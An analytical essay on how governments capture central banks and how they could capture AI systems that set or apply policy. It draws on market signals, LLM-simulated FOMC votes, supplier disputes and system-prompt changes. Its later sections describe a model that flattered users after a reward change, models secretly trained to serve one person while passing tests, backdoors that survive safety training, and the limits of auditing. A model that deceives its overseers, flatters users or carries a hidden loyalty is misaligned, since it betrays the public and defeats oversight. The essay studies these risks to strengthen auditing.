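The exchange rate gave no warning before Erdoğan dismissed Çetinkaya, the central bank governor, on a Saturday in July 2019. The lira fell 2.1 per cent on the Monday morning, ending two months of gains that Gulf News' *Lira sinks as traders fret over Turkish central bank credibility* calls a "world-beating rally". The Irish Times' *Turkish lira weakens 2.1% after central bank governor dismissed* explains that the fall was not larger because traders already expected rate cuts, Turkish ten-year bonds yielded 16.8 per cent, and investors were desperate for returns as central banks elsewhere leaned towards lower rates.

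Bank of America Merrill Lynch had forecast a cut of one percentage point that month, and strategists at Rabobank warned that a cut of a few points would be a major mistake. Uysal cut by 4.25 points. Investors had expected a cut but badly underestimated its size. Option prices were a little more informative, because even before the dismissal they had implied larger swings in the lira than in any other currency. But Turkey had been through a currency crisis the year before, which could explain those prices even if traders weren't worried that the governor would be dismissed.

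Markets reacted far more sharply to Ağbal's dismissal in March 2021. A dollar cost 7.22 lira on the Friday and 8.49 at the worst point on Monday, then about 7.95 after the finance minister promised to keep to free-market rules, according to 1lurer.am (2021). The cost of five-year default insurance rose from 305 to 464 basis points. The yield on ten-year lira bonds rose by 4.83 percentage points in a day, to 18.89 per cent, according to BloombergQuint's *Turkish Markets Slide as Agbal’s Exit Stokes Lira Turmoil*. According to The New Arab's *Turkish markets sink after Erdogan fires top banker*, the fall was a measure of the trust Ağbal had won in four months. It also means that few investors had expected the dismissal.

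That signal came only on the day Erdoğan regained control, but well before most of the damage. The new governor did not cut rates until September, and on 23 November a dollar cost 13.45 lira (Meyer, 2021, *Turkey's currency plummeted after Erdogan defied critics*). Anyone who sold lira for dollars at 7.95 in March avoided losing about two fifths of their savings' dollar value.

Gürkaynak and colleagues date the loss of control much earlier, to around 2010. If they are right, all of these signals came years late. Fitch even raised Turkey to investment grade in November 2012, and Moody's did the same in May 2013. The upgrades were reasonable because public debt was falling, but a government's debt can become safer even as its central bank weakens.

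### Argentina and Hungary

Argentina's country risk was falling in the months before Fernández claimed the reserves by decree in December 2009. It rose during her fight with Redrado and the courts, then fell once the government had won. By the end of 2010 it was around 500 basis points, below its level before the decree. Bondholders had reason to be calm, because the government was using the reserves to pay them and Argentina had settled with more of its old creditors that year.

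The peso gave even less warning, because the central bank managed its price. A dollar cost about 3.81 pesos when Fernández signed the decree and 3.86 when she got the money. In late 2011 the government restricted purchases of dollars, and people who wanted more had to buy them illegally. By the end of 2012, nine months after Congress rewrote the bank's charter, a dollar cost nearly 40 per cent more on the black market than at the official rate.

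Fidesz gained control of Hungary's rate-setting council in the spring of 2011, but the forint strengthened that season to about 265 per euro. Markets took alarm some nine months later. On 5 January 2012 the forint fell to a record low of about 324 per euro, the ten-year yield was above 10 per cent, and default insurance cost more than 700 basis points. The new central bank law and the collapse of loan talks contributed, but so did the euro area's debt crisis and the loss of Hungary's investment-grade rating.

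Orbán dropped his plan to merge the bank with the regulator about two weeks after the record low. By the end of 2012 the ten-year yield was only a little above 6 per cent, and in March 2013 he appointed Matolcsy governor. High yields probably helped stop the merger, but once they fell they were no longer an obstacle to the appointment.

### American yields

The American cases are harder to classify, because the Fed has so far kept control of its rates. The table gives the moves that followed each piece of news.

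| Date | News | Two-year yield | 30-year yield | Dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July 2025 | Reports that Trump would dismiss Powell | Down about 6 basis points | Up 11 basis points within an hour | Down over 1% against the euro |
| 26 August 2025 | Trump's dismissal of Cook | Down a few basis points | Up a few basis points | Slightly down |
| 12 January 2026 | Powell's disclosure of the investigation | Little changed | Slightly up | Down 0.3% |
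| 29 June 2026 | Supreme Court ruling for Cook | Up 2 basis points | Unchanged | Down 0.3% |

The market reaction in July 2025 to reports that Trump might fire Fed chair Jerome Powell best fits the textbook pattern. Reuters' *US yields slide amid turmoil involving Fed's Powell* (2025) reports that the two-year yield fell as low as 3.86 per cent while the 30-year yield reached an eight-week high of 5.08 per cent. Investors evidently expected lower rates soon and more inflation or risk later. American shares fell by as much as 1.16 per cent, according to Morningstar's *Will Trump Really Fire Powell?*. Trump denied the reports within the hour, and most of these moves faded. ING's *Rates Spark* called the episode a preview of what an actual dismissal would do.

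The later reactions were much smaller. In January 2026 Fortune (2026) wrote that traders had returned to "Sell America" mode, and gold rose 2.2 per cent to a record, but the dollar fell only 0.32 per cent. Briefing.com's *Bond Market Update* shows that the dollar fell about as much on the day of the Supreme Court's ruling, which was good news for the Fed's independence. Evidently we can infer little about the Fed from a fall of that size alone.

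The ruling also illustrates that prices respond to surprises. Ma (2026), in *The Supreme Court upholds Fed independence by saving Lisa Cook's job*, argued that the ruling had saved American debt from a crisis, yet yields barely moved. The justices had signalled their doubts about the dismissal at the hearing in January, so investors had months to prepare. Three days before the ruling, S&P reaffirmed its AA+ rating for American debt and called the Fed's credibility "unparalleled". Ma notes that much of S&P's wording resembled the previous year's, although Trump had since tried to dismiss a governor.

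A Bundesbank speech, *Central Bank Independence*, describes research by two of the bank's economists, Ivan Frankovic and Sören Karau, on Trump's posts and selected press reports since his return to office. When pressure on the Fed rose, Treasury yields and share prices fell, gold rose and the dollar weakened sharply. Market measures of expected inflation fell slightly, if they moved at all. In Trump's first term, by contrast, Bianchi and colleagues found that share prices rose after his tweets. The change, which the inflation measures alone would not have shown, suggests that investors now fear for American institutions more than they welcome lower interest rates.

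### Four decades of public demands

Baretti, Collodel and Zacché (2026), in *Jawboning the Fed*, tested whether traders react to such demands under other presidents too. They collected 11,696 Reuters articles from 1988 to 2025 and merged reports of the same event. They then used three language models to identify whether a serving politician had pressed the Fed for looser or tighter policy, and kept a label only if two models agreed. Human readers agreed with the models on about 81 per cent of a sample. Most of the models' errors were false alarms, which would make the measured effect too small.

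Each demand for easier money lowered the federal funds rate that traders expected for the current month by 0.91 basis points. The effect was 0.5 basis points on the rate expected three months ahead and faded at longer horizons. Demands for tighter money had no clear effect, though there were far fewer of them. The prices of two-year and ten-year inflation swaps, contracts that pay out according to future inflation, did not move. The dollar weakened a little. Traders seem to have expected the Fed to cut rates slightly earlier but still control inflation.

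Politicians also demand cuts when the economy is weak, and that weakness alone could lower expected rates. Baretti and colleagues therefore checked who had appointed the Fed's governors. When appointees of the president's party held a majority of the Board, each demand lowered expected rates by about 1.5 basis points more. A weak economy justifies the same cut whoever sits on the Board, so this is good evidence that traders consider whether pressure can succeed. The evidence is not conclusive, because only some presidents have had such a majority and their terms differed in other ways.

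The effect on the current month was larger outside Trump's presidencies, at 1.58 basis points. Traders may have stopped treating each demand as news once the demands came almost daily, or they may have doubted that Trump would succeed. If the first explanation is right, market reactions weaken as pressure becomes constant, which is when a warning would be most useful.

### What surveys pick up

Surveys avoid the premiums that distort bond yields, but they can be slow to change. The professional forecasters in Drechsel's data took about three years to expect more inflation. Their forecasts were also slow to diverge, so even disagreement among experts is a late signal.

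Forecasters' expectations of how the central bank will react may give better warning than markets or inflation expectations. The New York Fed asks bond dealers where the policy rate will be at the end of the year under nine combinations of inflation and unemployment. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) compares two of these surveys, each taken about eight months before the year-end in question. In the earlier survey, the typical dealer expected the rate to be 0.96 percentage points higher for each extra point of inflation. In the later one, that figure fell to 0.58, while the expected response to unemployment changed little.

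This resembles the fall in $\phi$ that Gürkaynak and colleagues found in Turkey, and it could show up before inflation rises. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because a central bank may need more than eight months to respond in full. Dealers may also have attributed the inflation to tariffs or oil, and a fully independent bank might wait out a temporary rise in prices.

Household inflation expectations are much harder to interpret, because politics shapes people's answers. For *Central Bank Communication with the Polarized Public* (2025), Kuang, Weber and Xie surveyed Americans on the day of Trump's inauguration in January 2025. More than 5,600 people took part, according to the Becker Friedman Institute. Those who thought the Fed shared their politics considered it more independent, trusted it more and expected lower inflation. Supporters of a president who captured the Fed might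 therefore become less worried about inflation.

*Partisan Trust in the Federal Reserve* (Binder, Couture and Smit, 2025) reports surveys taken before and after the same inauguration. Republicans still trusted the Fed less than Democrats did, even with a Republican president, but they expected much lower inflation. When asked what would drive inflation, people mostly mentioned tariffs and Trump. So expectations responded to politics, but not mainly because of views about the Fed's independence.

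If half the public raises its inflation forecast by a point after an attack on the Fed and the other half lowers its forecast by a point, the average stays the same. Someone looking for signs of capture would need to watch the gap between the two groups, and even then partisanship might explain it.

### Why calm can mislead

Calm prices may mean that investors expect the central bank's defenders to win. In January 2026, State Street's *Markets still view Fed independence as intact* argued that markets reacted quietly to the investigation of Powell because courts had kept Cook in office and the Board had reappointed 11 of the 12 Reserve Bank presidents. That is a sensible reason for calm, but it means senators and judges can't treat the calm as proof that the Fed doesn't need their help.

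Politicians also watch markets and may back down when prices fall. On 21 April 2025, as Trump attacked Powell, the S&P 500 share index fell by more than 2 per cent. The next day Trump said he had no intention of dismissing him. In July, within an hour of another sell-off, Trump denied reports that he would fire Powell, and gamblers on Polymarket, a betting site, cut the chance of Powell's dismissal that year from 40 to 20 per cent, according to MNI's *Trump Rejects Reports Of Firing Powell, Keeps Door Open For 'Fraud' Reasons*. Days later, news reports said that Bessent had advised Trump against firing Powell. Trump also had legal reasons to hesitate, so markets were probably not the only restraint.

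Market prices understate the danger when investors expect a president to back down. Suppose that dismissing Powell for good would raise the 30-year yield by 50 basis points, but investors see an 80% chance that Trump would back down. The yield would then rise by only 10 basis points. Each retreat gives investors more reason to expect another, so the next reaction may be smaller and do less to restrain him. One strategist told Morningstar in July 2025 that reactions to the threats against Powell were already weaker than earlier in the year.

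Market prices can help a president get the rate cut he demands. Baretti and colleagues cite evidence that central banks take account of the interest rates investors expect. If a public demand makes traders expect a cut, the Fed may be more inclined to cut, even if the demand persuaded none of its officials. In their data, futures prices moved 0.5 to 0.8 basis points closer to the rate the Fed eventually set with each demand, and about three times as much on days when expected rates also fell. But a weak economy often gave the Fed its own reason to cut on those days, so Baretti and colleagues treat this as only suggestive.

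A government that falsifies its inflation figures also distorts breakeven inflation, because inflation-linked bonds pay according to the official index. Suppose investors in a country like Argentina after 2007 expect prices to rise by 22 per cent but the official index by only 10. If an ordinary bond yields 25 per cent, they will buy a linked bond only if it yields about 15 per cent on top of the index. Breakeven inflation, the difference between the two yields, is then a reassuring 10 per cent. The linked bond's high "real" yield is the warning, but an observer could mistake it for fear of default. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose head Trump dismissed in August 2025, compiles the consumer price index that determines payments on American linked bonds. Nobody has shown that officials altered the index.

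### False alarms

American households' inflation expectations for the next year reached their highest level in more than four decades in the University of Michigan's April 2025 survey, according to Axios' *Fed data* (2025). The sweeping tariffs Trump had just announced are a much simpler explanation for the jump than his attacks on Powell that month. The interviews took place before he suspended many of the tariffs.

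Commentators can make the same mistake with breakevens. Blockworks reported on a chart showing the five-year American breakeven rising while oil prices, which it normally follows, were flat or falling. The analyst thought investors were starting to worry about the Fed's independence. That is possible, but tariffs also raise inflation over the next few years without raising oil prices. A rise in the forward rate for years six to ten would have been stronger evidence.

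Short-term yields also produce false alarms, because they fall when traders expect a weak economy to bring rate cuts. When the investigation of Powell became public in January 2026, traders already expected half a point of cuts because the labour market was weak, according to Morningstar's *Fed independence threatened as Trump’s DoJ targets Powell*. The Fed never made those cuts, and its next move was to raise rates.

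## How could a government capture an AI system that sets or applies policy?

An AI policy system sets, recommends or applies public policy, such as interest rates, benefits or contracts. The newest ones run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce text. Usually a company trains the model and a government body decides what to use it for. A government that wants different decisions can switch to another model, get the existing one retrained, or rewrite the system's objectives. Markets would give little warning of such a change, because investors study what central bankers say but don't trade on the instructions of a system that scores bids for road contracts.

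### What governments use now

The best-known example is in Albania. In January 2025 the government launched Diella, a chatbot to help citizens use its online services. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026). That September the prime minister, Edi Rama, named Diella a minister and put it in charge of public procurement, the state's purchasing of goods and services. He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", since software can't be bribed or intimidated (Tirana Times, *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis*, 2025).

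Diella has not done much of this yet. In *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, Shehu (2026) found that it was still a chatbot and quoted an IT expert who saw no public evidence that it made decisions by itself. On 17 November 2026, Rama presented a new centralised purchasing system in which AI will analyse risk (Koha Jonë, *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve*, 2026). He has promised that auditors will be able to trace every step and that committees will still make the final decision (Telegrafi, *Albania, the first in the region to modernize public procurement*).

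AKSHI is an office under the prime minister's authority, according to Tirana Times, so Rama controls the body that runs the system meant to police his government's contracts. Prosecutors accuse AKSHI's leaders of rigging tenders for a criminal group, though IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders and that the investigation continues. The committees are only a partial safeguard. If the system flags 50 of 1,000 tenders as risky, officials will look hardest at those 50, so anyone who can keep a tender off the list has less need to influence a committee.

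Other governments use language models for more routine work. Albania uses AI to translate EU law and align its own laws with it, according to *AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026). The British government built Consult, a tool that sorts responses to public consultations into themes. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to US federal agencies for a dollar. Officials still make the decisions in these cases, but a summary that leaves out an objection can influence what they decide.

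Few central banks are ready to let AI set interest rates, but more and more use it to streamline their operations, Kihara reported for Reuters. Michele Bullock, the governor of Australia's central bank, said in September 2025 that the bank was not using AI to set policy.

### A simulated Federal Reserve

The closest thing to an AI central bank is a research project. In *FOMC In Silico*, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2025) simulated the FOMC with twelve copies of an OpenAI language model. They gave each copy the same economic data and a description of a real member based on that person's career, speeches and past views. The simulated members each proposed a rate, then debated and voted.

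The first test was the July 2025 meeting, when the target range for the federal funds rate was 4.25 to 4.5 per cent. The simulated committee voted unanimously for 4.42 per cent, which left the range unchanged. The real committee also left it unchanged, but two governors, Christopher Waller and Michelle Bowman, voted for a cut.

Kazinnik and Sinclair then added political pressure. They tilted the chairman's proposal towards lower rates, removed the extra weight of the chairman's vote, and penalised dissent in favour of higher rates more than dissent in favour of lower ones, because Trump might soon choose a chairman who wanted cuts. The simulated Waller dissented in 88 per cent of the runs, while some others moved towards higher rates. The average result fell only to 4.38 per cent, so the range still didn't change. The simulation shows how pressure might split a committee, but it is weak evidence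 that real officials would respond this way, because Kazinnik and Sinclair wrote the members' incentives into it.

For a later version, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) first checked the simulation against 218 real meetings from 2000 to June 2026. It missed the actual rate by 8.3 basis points on average, and in 91 per cent of meetings it correctly predicted whether the rate would rise, fall or stay the same. The model could recall the outcome of nearly all the meetings when asked, which may have made the test too easy. But the simulation's errors were only slightly larger for the 22 meetings held after the model's training data ended.

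They then simulated the July 2026 meeting with a president who demanded a rate one percentage point lower. In one version only the chairman felt the pressure, and in the other every member knew about it. Further experiments changed the chairman, the mandate and the members.

| Change | Effect on the simulated rate |
|---|---|
| Chairman secretly proposes exactly what the president wants | About 0 |
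| Public campaign for a cut of one point | −10 basis points |
| Public campaign for a rise of one point | +12 basis points |
| Warsh as chairman instead of Powell | About −2 basis points |
| Mandate covers inflation only (2021–22) | About +6 basis points |
| Four of twelve seats go to members who favour low rates, not high ones | −168 basis points after four meetings |

The secret demand failed because nearly all the other members voted against the chairman's proposal, and the rules then set the rate at the committee's median. The public campaign contained no economic news, yet it moved the members' own preferences about a tenth of the way towards the demand. The experiments used different scenarios, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but changing members had a far larger effect than the other methods.

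Kazinnik and Sinclair think Nixon's pressure on Burns worked the same way, through beliefs the committee shared. The FOMC's records don't fit this well, since Burns more than once got lower rates than most of his colleagues wanted. Real chairmen seem to have more power over their colleagues than the simulated one.

If a government let a committee like this set actual interest rates, the committee would be easier to capture than the experiments suggest. Kazinnik and Sinclair replaced four members by giving the model four different descriptions. But the same model is behind all twelve members, so retraining it would change every member at once. The rule that sends a rejected proposal back to the median is software, so it could be changed too.

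### Where the behaviour comes from

Suppose a benefits agency uses a language model to recommend whether to approve claims. The model's developer first trains it on a huge body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge and many of its assumptions. The developer then trains it with rewards. People or other models grade sample answers, and the training makes the kinds that score well more likely. Many developers also write a specification, a document that describes how the model should behave and guides this training. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution.

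The agency then chooses a version of the model and writes standing instructions, often called a system prompt, which the model receives before every claim. Claimants normally don't see these instructions. Finally, the model receives the claim and any records the agency attaches.

| Source of behaviour | Who can change it | How fast | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer, or anyone who can slip material in | Months for a new model | Data records, but it is hard to link behaviour to particular texts |
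| Reward | The developer | Days to weeks | The developer's internal records and a new version |
| Specification | The developer, perhaps at a customer's or regulator's demand | Minutes to edit, longer to train in | Easy to compare if the developer publishes each version |
| Standing instructions | The agency or its supplier | Minutes | A log entry, if anyone keeps a log |
| Model version | The agency or its supplier | Hours to months | A contract or version number, though a supplier may update a model under the same name |
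| Inputs | Whoever supplies the data | At once | The case file |

The changes a government can make without its supplier, such as rewriting the system's standing instructions, are also the fastest. But these instructions are plain text, so an auditor who obtains them can read them in minutes, while nobody can read a model's goals from the billions of numbers that training produces. An honest audit could therefore prove a change to the instructions more easily than a change made through training.

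### Switching model or supplier

A government can capture an AI policy system by replacing it, without altering the model inside. For example, it can run several models on last year's claims and buy the one that approves the fewest. Trump could not test Warsh this way before appointing him Fed chair.

The clearest case of a government punishing a supplier for its terms is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, though it concerned military use rather than policy decisions. Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. Officials argued that the military should be free to use what it buys for any lawful purpose, a reasonable position in a democracy where elected leaders, not companies, answer for the armed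 forces.

In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

The government made two designations under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by 2 to 1. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

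The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The argument has some merit, because a supplier that can retrain a model could change how a ministry's system behaves without telling the ministry. But if the ministry runs its own copy to prevent this, it can then retrain the model itself, and the supplier can no longer object.

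### Retraining under the same name

An AI system can change quickly while keeping the same name. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. It said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the rewards that had kept flattery in check. Users noticed the change because the flattery was absurd, but people would struggle to notice if a benefits system became 2 per cent stricter.

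China's government shapes training openly, by regulation. Rules in force since August 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to overthrow the state. A technical standard of February 2024 set tests for compliance. A developer must sample each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the sample is illegal or harmful. The finished model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions. It must also answer at least 95 per cent of another set, on subjects such as China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making the model avoid politics.

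China's rules also cover discrimination and privacy, and the government defends them as protecting security and the public interest. They are public, lawful and general, which would normally suggest democratic direction, but Chinese voters can't remove the government that wrote them.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. The centre works for a rival government, so its choice of questions may be biased. But the American search company Perplexity had also found DeepSeek's R1 model evasive on subjects that China censors. In February 2025 it published a version retrained to answer questions about them, using about 40,000 example questions. Perplexity did not need DeepSeek's permission because anyone could download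 the model. A government could likewise retrain a downloadable model to avoid certain subjects or repeat its own narratives.

A government needs the developer's help to capture a closed model, and it may try to compel that help. During the dispute over Claude, American officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing private industry in the national interest, to make Anthropic supply what they wanted. They chose the supply-chain designation instead.

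Checking retraining data is not enough to rule out harm. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Changing the objectives

A few lines of standing instructions can bias an AI system. In February 2025, while Elon Musk was working for Trump's administration, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, found that its instructions included a line telling it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had not asked for approval, and the company removed the line.

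On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation in the early morning. The company promised to publish the instructions and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Publication did not prevent the next failure. In July xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and on 8 July Grok praised Hitler on the social network X. The company deleted that instruction but put most of the blame on another update, live for 16 hours, which had restored old instructions to match the tone of the posts Grok replied to and not to be afraid of offending people. Six days after the Hitler posts, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

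There is no evidence that any government ordered these changes. People discovered them because the results were bizarre and Grok repeated its instructions when users asked. An instruction to give slightly more weight to one side's sources would probably have gone unnoticed for longer.

Governments can also put their demands in a contract. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It includes examples of real failures, such as a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures. Suppliers can comply by disclosing the model's instructions, specifications or test results, which would help outsiders as well as officials. A supplier that breaks the terms may have to pay for removing its model.

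A government is entitled to decide what it buys, and the order is public and covers only federal purchases, although a company may prefer to change the one model it sells to everybody. The difficulty is that officials judge whether a model is neutral and can end a contract if they decide it isn't, which gives them some influence over every answer the supplier trains its model to give. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models must not favour, but it names no ideology that its own supporters hold.

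The measure of success is easier to overlook than the instructions or the contract. Suppose an AI system scores two bids for a road. Bid A costs €10 million and scores 80 out of 100 for quality, while bid B costs €11 million and scores 95. Bid A gets 100 points for price because it is cheaper, and bid B gets 91.

| Weight on price and quality | Bid A | Bid B |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 94.0 | 92.1 |
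| 60% and 40% | 92.0 | 92.5 |

Moving ten points of weight from price to quality gives the contract to B, without retraining the model or changing the bids. A minister can defend either set of weights, since a cheaper road may wear out sooner, so it matters whether the minister chose them before or after seeing the bids. The same applies to the inflation target of an AI system that sets interest rates, since a higher target justifies lower rates, as in Turkey.

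### Hidden loyalties

In all these routes, somebody could in principle find the change. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns of one that nobody finds. It argues that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and civil servants, any of whom might refuse. If AI systems do that work, power depends on whom the systems obey. A leader could openly demand that they obey one person, but others would at least see the danger. Someone with enough access at a developer could instead train a model to serve that person secretly while behaving normally in tests. As AI models do more of the work of building their successors, a model with a secret loyalty could pass it on to them.

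A captured AI system might serve a company's chief executive rather than a minister, in which case the government would be the victim. A government that expected to lose an election could also leave such a system behind for its successor.

Experiments support parts of this argument. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that a model could keep a hidden behaviour through safety training meant to remove it. In March 2025 Anthropic gave four teams a model it had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which like most government customers could only put questions to the model, failed to find it.

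The weakest step is the assumption that a plotter could keep the secret, because training a leading model involves many people and leaves many records. Nobody has publicly identified a secret loyalty in a model on the market, which is mildly reassuring, though a successfully hidden one would also go unreported.

*AI Integrity* (2026) agrees that testing a model from the outside is unlikely to uncover such loyalties. It recommends inspecting models throughout training and keeping cryptographically signed records of each version, with its training data and test results, so that auditors can detect unauthorised changes. It concedes that inspecting the largest models is expensive and that attackers can design loyalties to evade inspection. Signed records would help most against a rogue employee or a foreign spy. They would help less if a government ordered the change and the developer agreed,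 because the new version would carry a valid signature.

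## Which lessons from central banks hold for AI systems, and which fail?

The cases suggest six predictions about what governments will do with AI policy systems. There is no documented case yet of a government capturing such a system, so they apply evidence about people to software. The last column gives the evidence that would disprove each prediction.

| Prediction | Central bank evidence | What would prove it wrong for AI |
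|---|---|---|
| Choosing who decides gives more control than giving orders | Burns already favoured the easing of 1970 | Governments get what they want by rewriting instructions and rarely bother to switch models |
| Legal protection delays capture but doesn't prevent it | Redrado lasted three weeks after his dismissal | A protected system keeps its objectives under a government determined to change them |
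| An agreeable decision-maker leaves less trace than a coerced one | Nixon's tapes record only the disagreements | Auditors detect a biased choice of model as easily as a rewritten instruction |
| The costs come after the election | American inflation in 1973 and 1974 | The harm appears before the vote |
| Policy can recover while the power to interfere remains | Turkey since 2023 | Governments that repair a system also give up the power to change it |
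| Open overreach rallies defenders | The investigation of Powell | Governments openly alter systems and nobody resists |

### Orders, appointments and traces

Nixon had to press Burns for months in 1971 because a chairman can argue, delay and refuse. A language model mostly follows its standing instructions, so a minister who can write them has less need to find a like-minded model. The prediction that governments will appoint like-minded decision-makers is therefore weaker for AI. Choosing a like-minded model would still suit a government that wants an innocent explanation, because an agency that bought the strictest of five models could truthfully say it had held a competition.

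That choice is easier to check afterwards than the choice of a governor. Nobody can find out what William McChesney Martin would have done as Fed chairman in 1971, but an auditor can run the four rejected models on the claims that the agency used to compare them. The same method catches retraining. Suppose a benefits system approved 6,000 of 10,000 claims last year and its updated version approves 5,880 of 10,000 this year. Chance alone typically moves the difference between two such years by about 0.7 percentage points, so a fall of 1.2 points proves little, and the claimants may have changed too. If the auditor runs both versions on the same 10,000 claims and the gap is still 120, at least 120 claims have switched from yes to no, and someone can read them. (A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so the auditor should run each claim several times.)

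The prediction that an agreeable decision-maker leaves little trace could therefore fail for AI, but only if somebody has kept the old version of the model and the case files, and lets an outsider re-run the model on them. Re-running is less informative about interest rates, because it can show what rate an old version would have set but not what the economy would then have done. The model may also simply repeat the outcomes of past meetings from its training data.

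### Fewer witnesses, faster changes

Much of what we know about the central banks comes from people who described political pressure or resisted it. Burns kept a journal, Ehrlichman wrote a memoir, Redrado forced his government into court and Király resigned in protest. An AI system cannot do any of this. Its developer may train it to refuse certain requests, but whoever controls the training can remove the refusal. Any warning has to come from the engineers, officials, suppliers and claimants around it, and a government can keep most of them from knowing that the system has changed.

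Replacing a model also costs little. Erdoğan's dismissal of Ağbal set off a market panic, whereas an agency that switches models pays for a new contract and some testing. The new model applies to every decision at once, while a president has to win over a rate-setting committee seat by seat. This speed helps auditors, because a change that affects every case on the same date should leave a visible break in the statistics.

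The prediction about defenders probably holds for open attacks. Powell was able to record a video about the investigation, and Anthropic was able to sue over its treatment by the Pentagon. But a government that can change a system quietly has less reason to attack anyone openly, and the people harmed by the change may not know about one another.

### Elections and repairs

Whether the costs come after the election depends on the policy. An AI system that cut interest rates would produce the same delayed inflation as a human committee, because the delay comes from how people set prices and wages. A system that built roads cheaply would please voters now and leave the repairs for later. Stricter decisions on benefits hurt claimants immediately, so a government would be more likely to make the system more lenient before an election and stricter afterwards.

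An auditor could test for this if the agency stores every version of the system with its dates of use. The auditor would run the same claims through each version and check whether those used before elections approve more. This test would hold the cases constant, whereas tests of Nordhaus's theory have to separate politics from everything else that changes in an economy.

Repair would be far easier for an AI system than it has been in Turkey. An agency can restore an old version in hours, then find and pay the claims that the altered version wrongly refused. But whoever restores the old version can remove it again just as quickly, whereas Erdoğan at least risks a run on the lira if he reverses course. So the prediction that policy recovers while the power to interfere remains will, I expect, hold more strongly for AI than for central banks.

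### What the law can protect

Legal protection has so far kept Lisa Cook in office as a Fed governor, more than 15 months after Trump announced her dismissal. But her Supreme Court victory was narrow, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The court required a hearing, but it may be in writing only. The court also rejected both Trump's loose definition of "cause" and Cook's strict one, and left the exact meaning open. Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) concludes that a president who establishes cause more carefully could still dismiss a governor.

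A law can protect the officials who control an AI system and forbid changes to the system, but an agency could still keep the system and ignore its recommendations. Fernández similarly took reserves from Argentina's central bank while leaving the bank's protection from orders in its charter.

### One target and a daily verdict

The comparison between central banks and AI systems is weakest where success is hard to measure. Anyone can check a central bank's published inflation target against the monthly price figures, and investors risk their own money every day on their judgment of the bank. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that this is why legislators can oversee central bankers who know much more than they do. Legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and influence the next appointment. These checks work separately,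 so a secretive bank can still be answerable to a committee.

Most policy has no such number. A benefits system that refuses 40 per cent of claims may be too strict, too generous or about right, and nobody can tell without deciding a sample of claims again by hand. Rost writes mainly about an AI far more capable than its overseers, and he argues that the checks on it would fail together because they all rely on the overseers' ability to judge its work. Something similar could happen with much simpler systems if the only people able to evaluate them work for the supplier.

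Central banks are somewhat harder to judge than this suggests. Argentina falsified its price index, the Fed has a goal for jobs as well as prices, and investors mostly noticed interference only on the day it happened. An AI procurement system would not produce even those late signals. The central bank record is therefore a poor guide to how quickly anyone would discover a captured AI system, though it may still be a good one to why a government would want to capture it.

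### Who should set the objectives?

Elected governments are supposed to choose what policy aims for, and protecting an AI system from them could take that choice away. Paul Tucker, who spent three decades at the Bank of England, complains in *Unelected Power* (Tucker, 2023) that unelected people hold too much government power, and he wants principles for deciding when to delegate it. In his book of the same name, he accepts independent agencies if the legislature can state a goal that outsiders can monitor, the public's preferences are fairly settled, politicians have trouble sticking to the goal themselves, and the agency does not make big choices about who gains and who loses. According to a review in Inside Story, Tucker also wants ordinary legislation, national public debate and leaders with "an ethic of self-restraint".

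Setting interest rates passes most of these tests, whether done by people or an AI system. Scoring bids for public contracts passes some, because ministers are tempted to favour their friends, but fails others, because how much weight to give quality is a political choice. Setting benefit levels fails because it decides who gains and who loses. An AI system could still apply benefit rules that parliament has written, but on Tucker's conditions it should not write them.

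Katz and Miran (2024) take the democratic objection further, arguing that independence without accountability protects the status quo at the Fed. They want the president to be able to dismiss governors at will, with stronger Reserve Banks to balance that power. Miran later joined the Fed's Board while on leave from the White House, which shows who might benefit from the argument but doesn't refute it.

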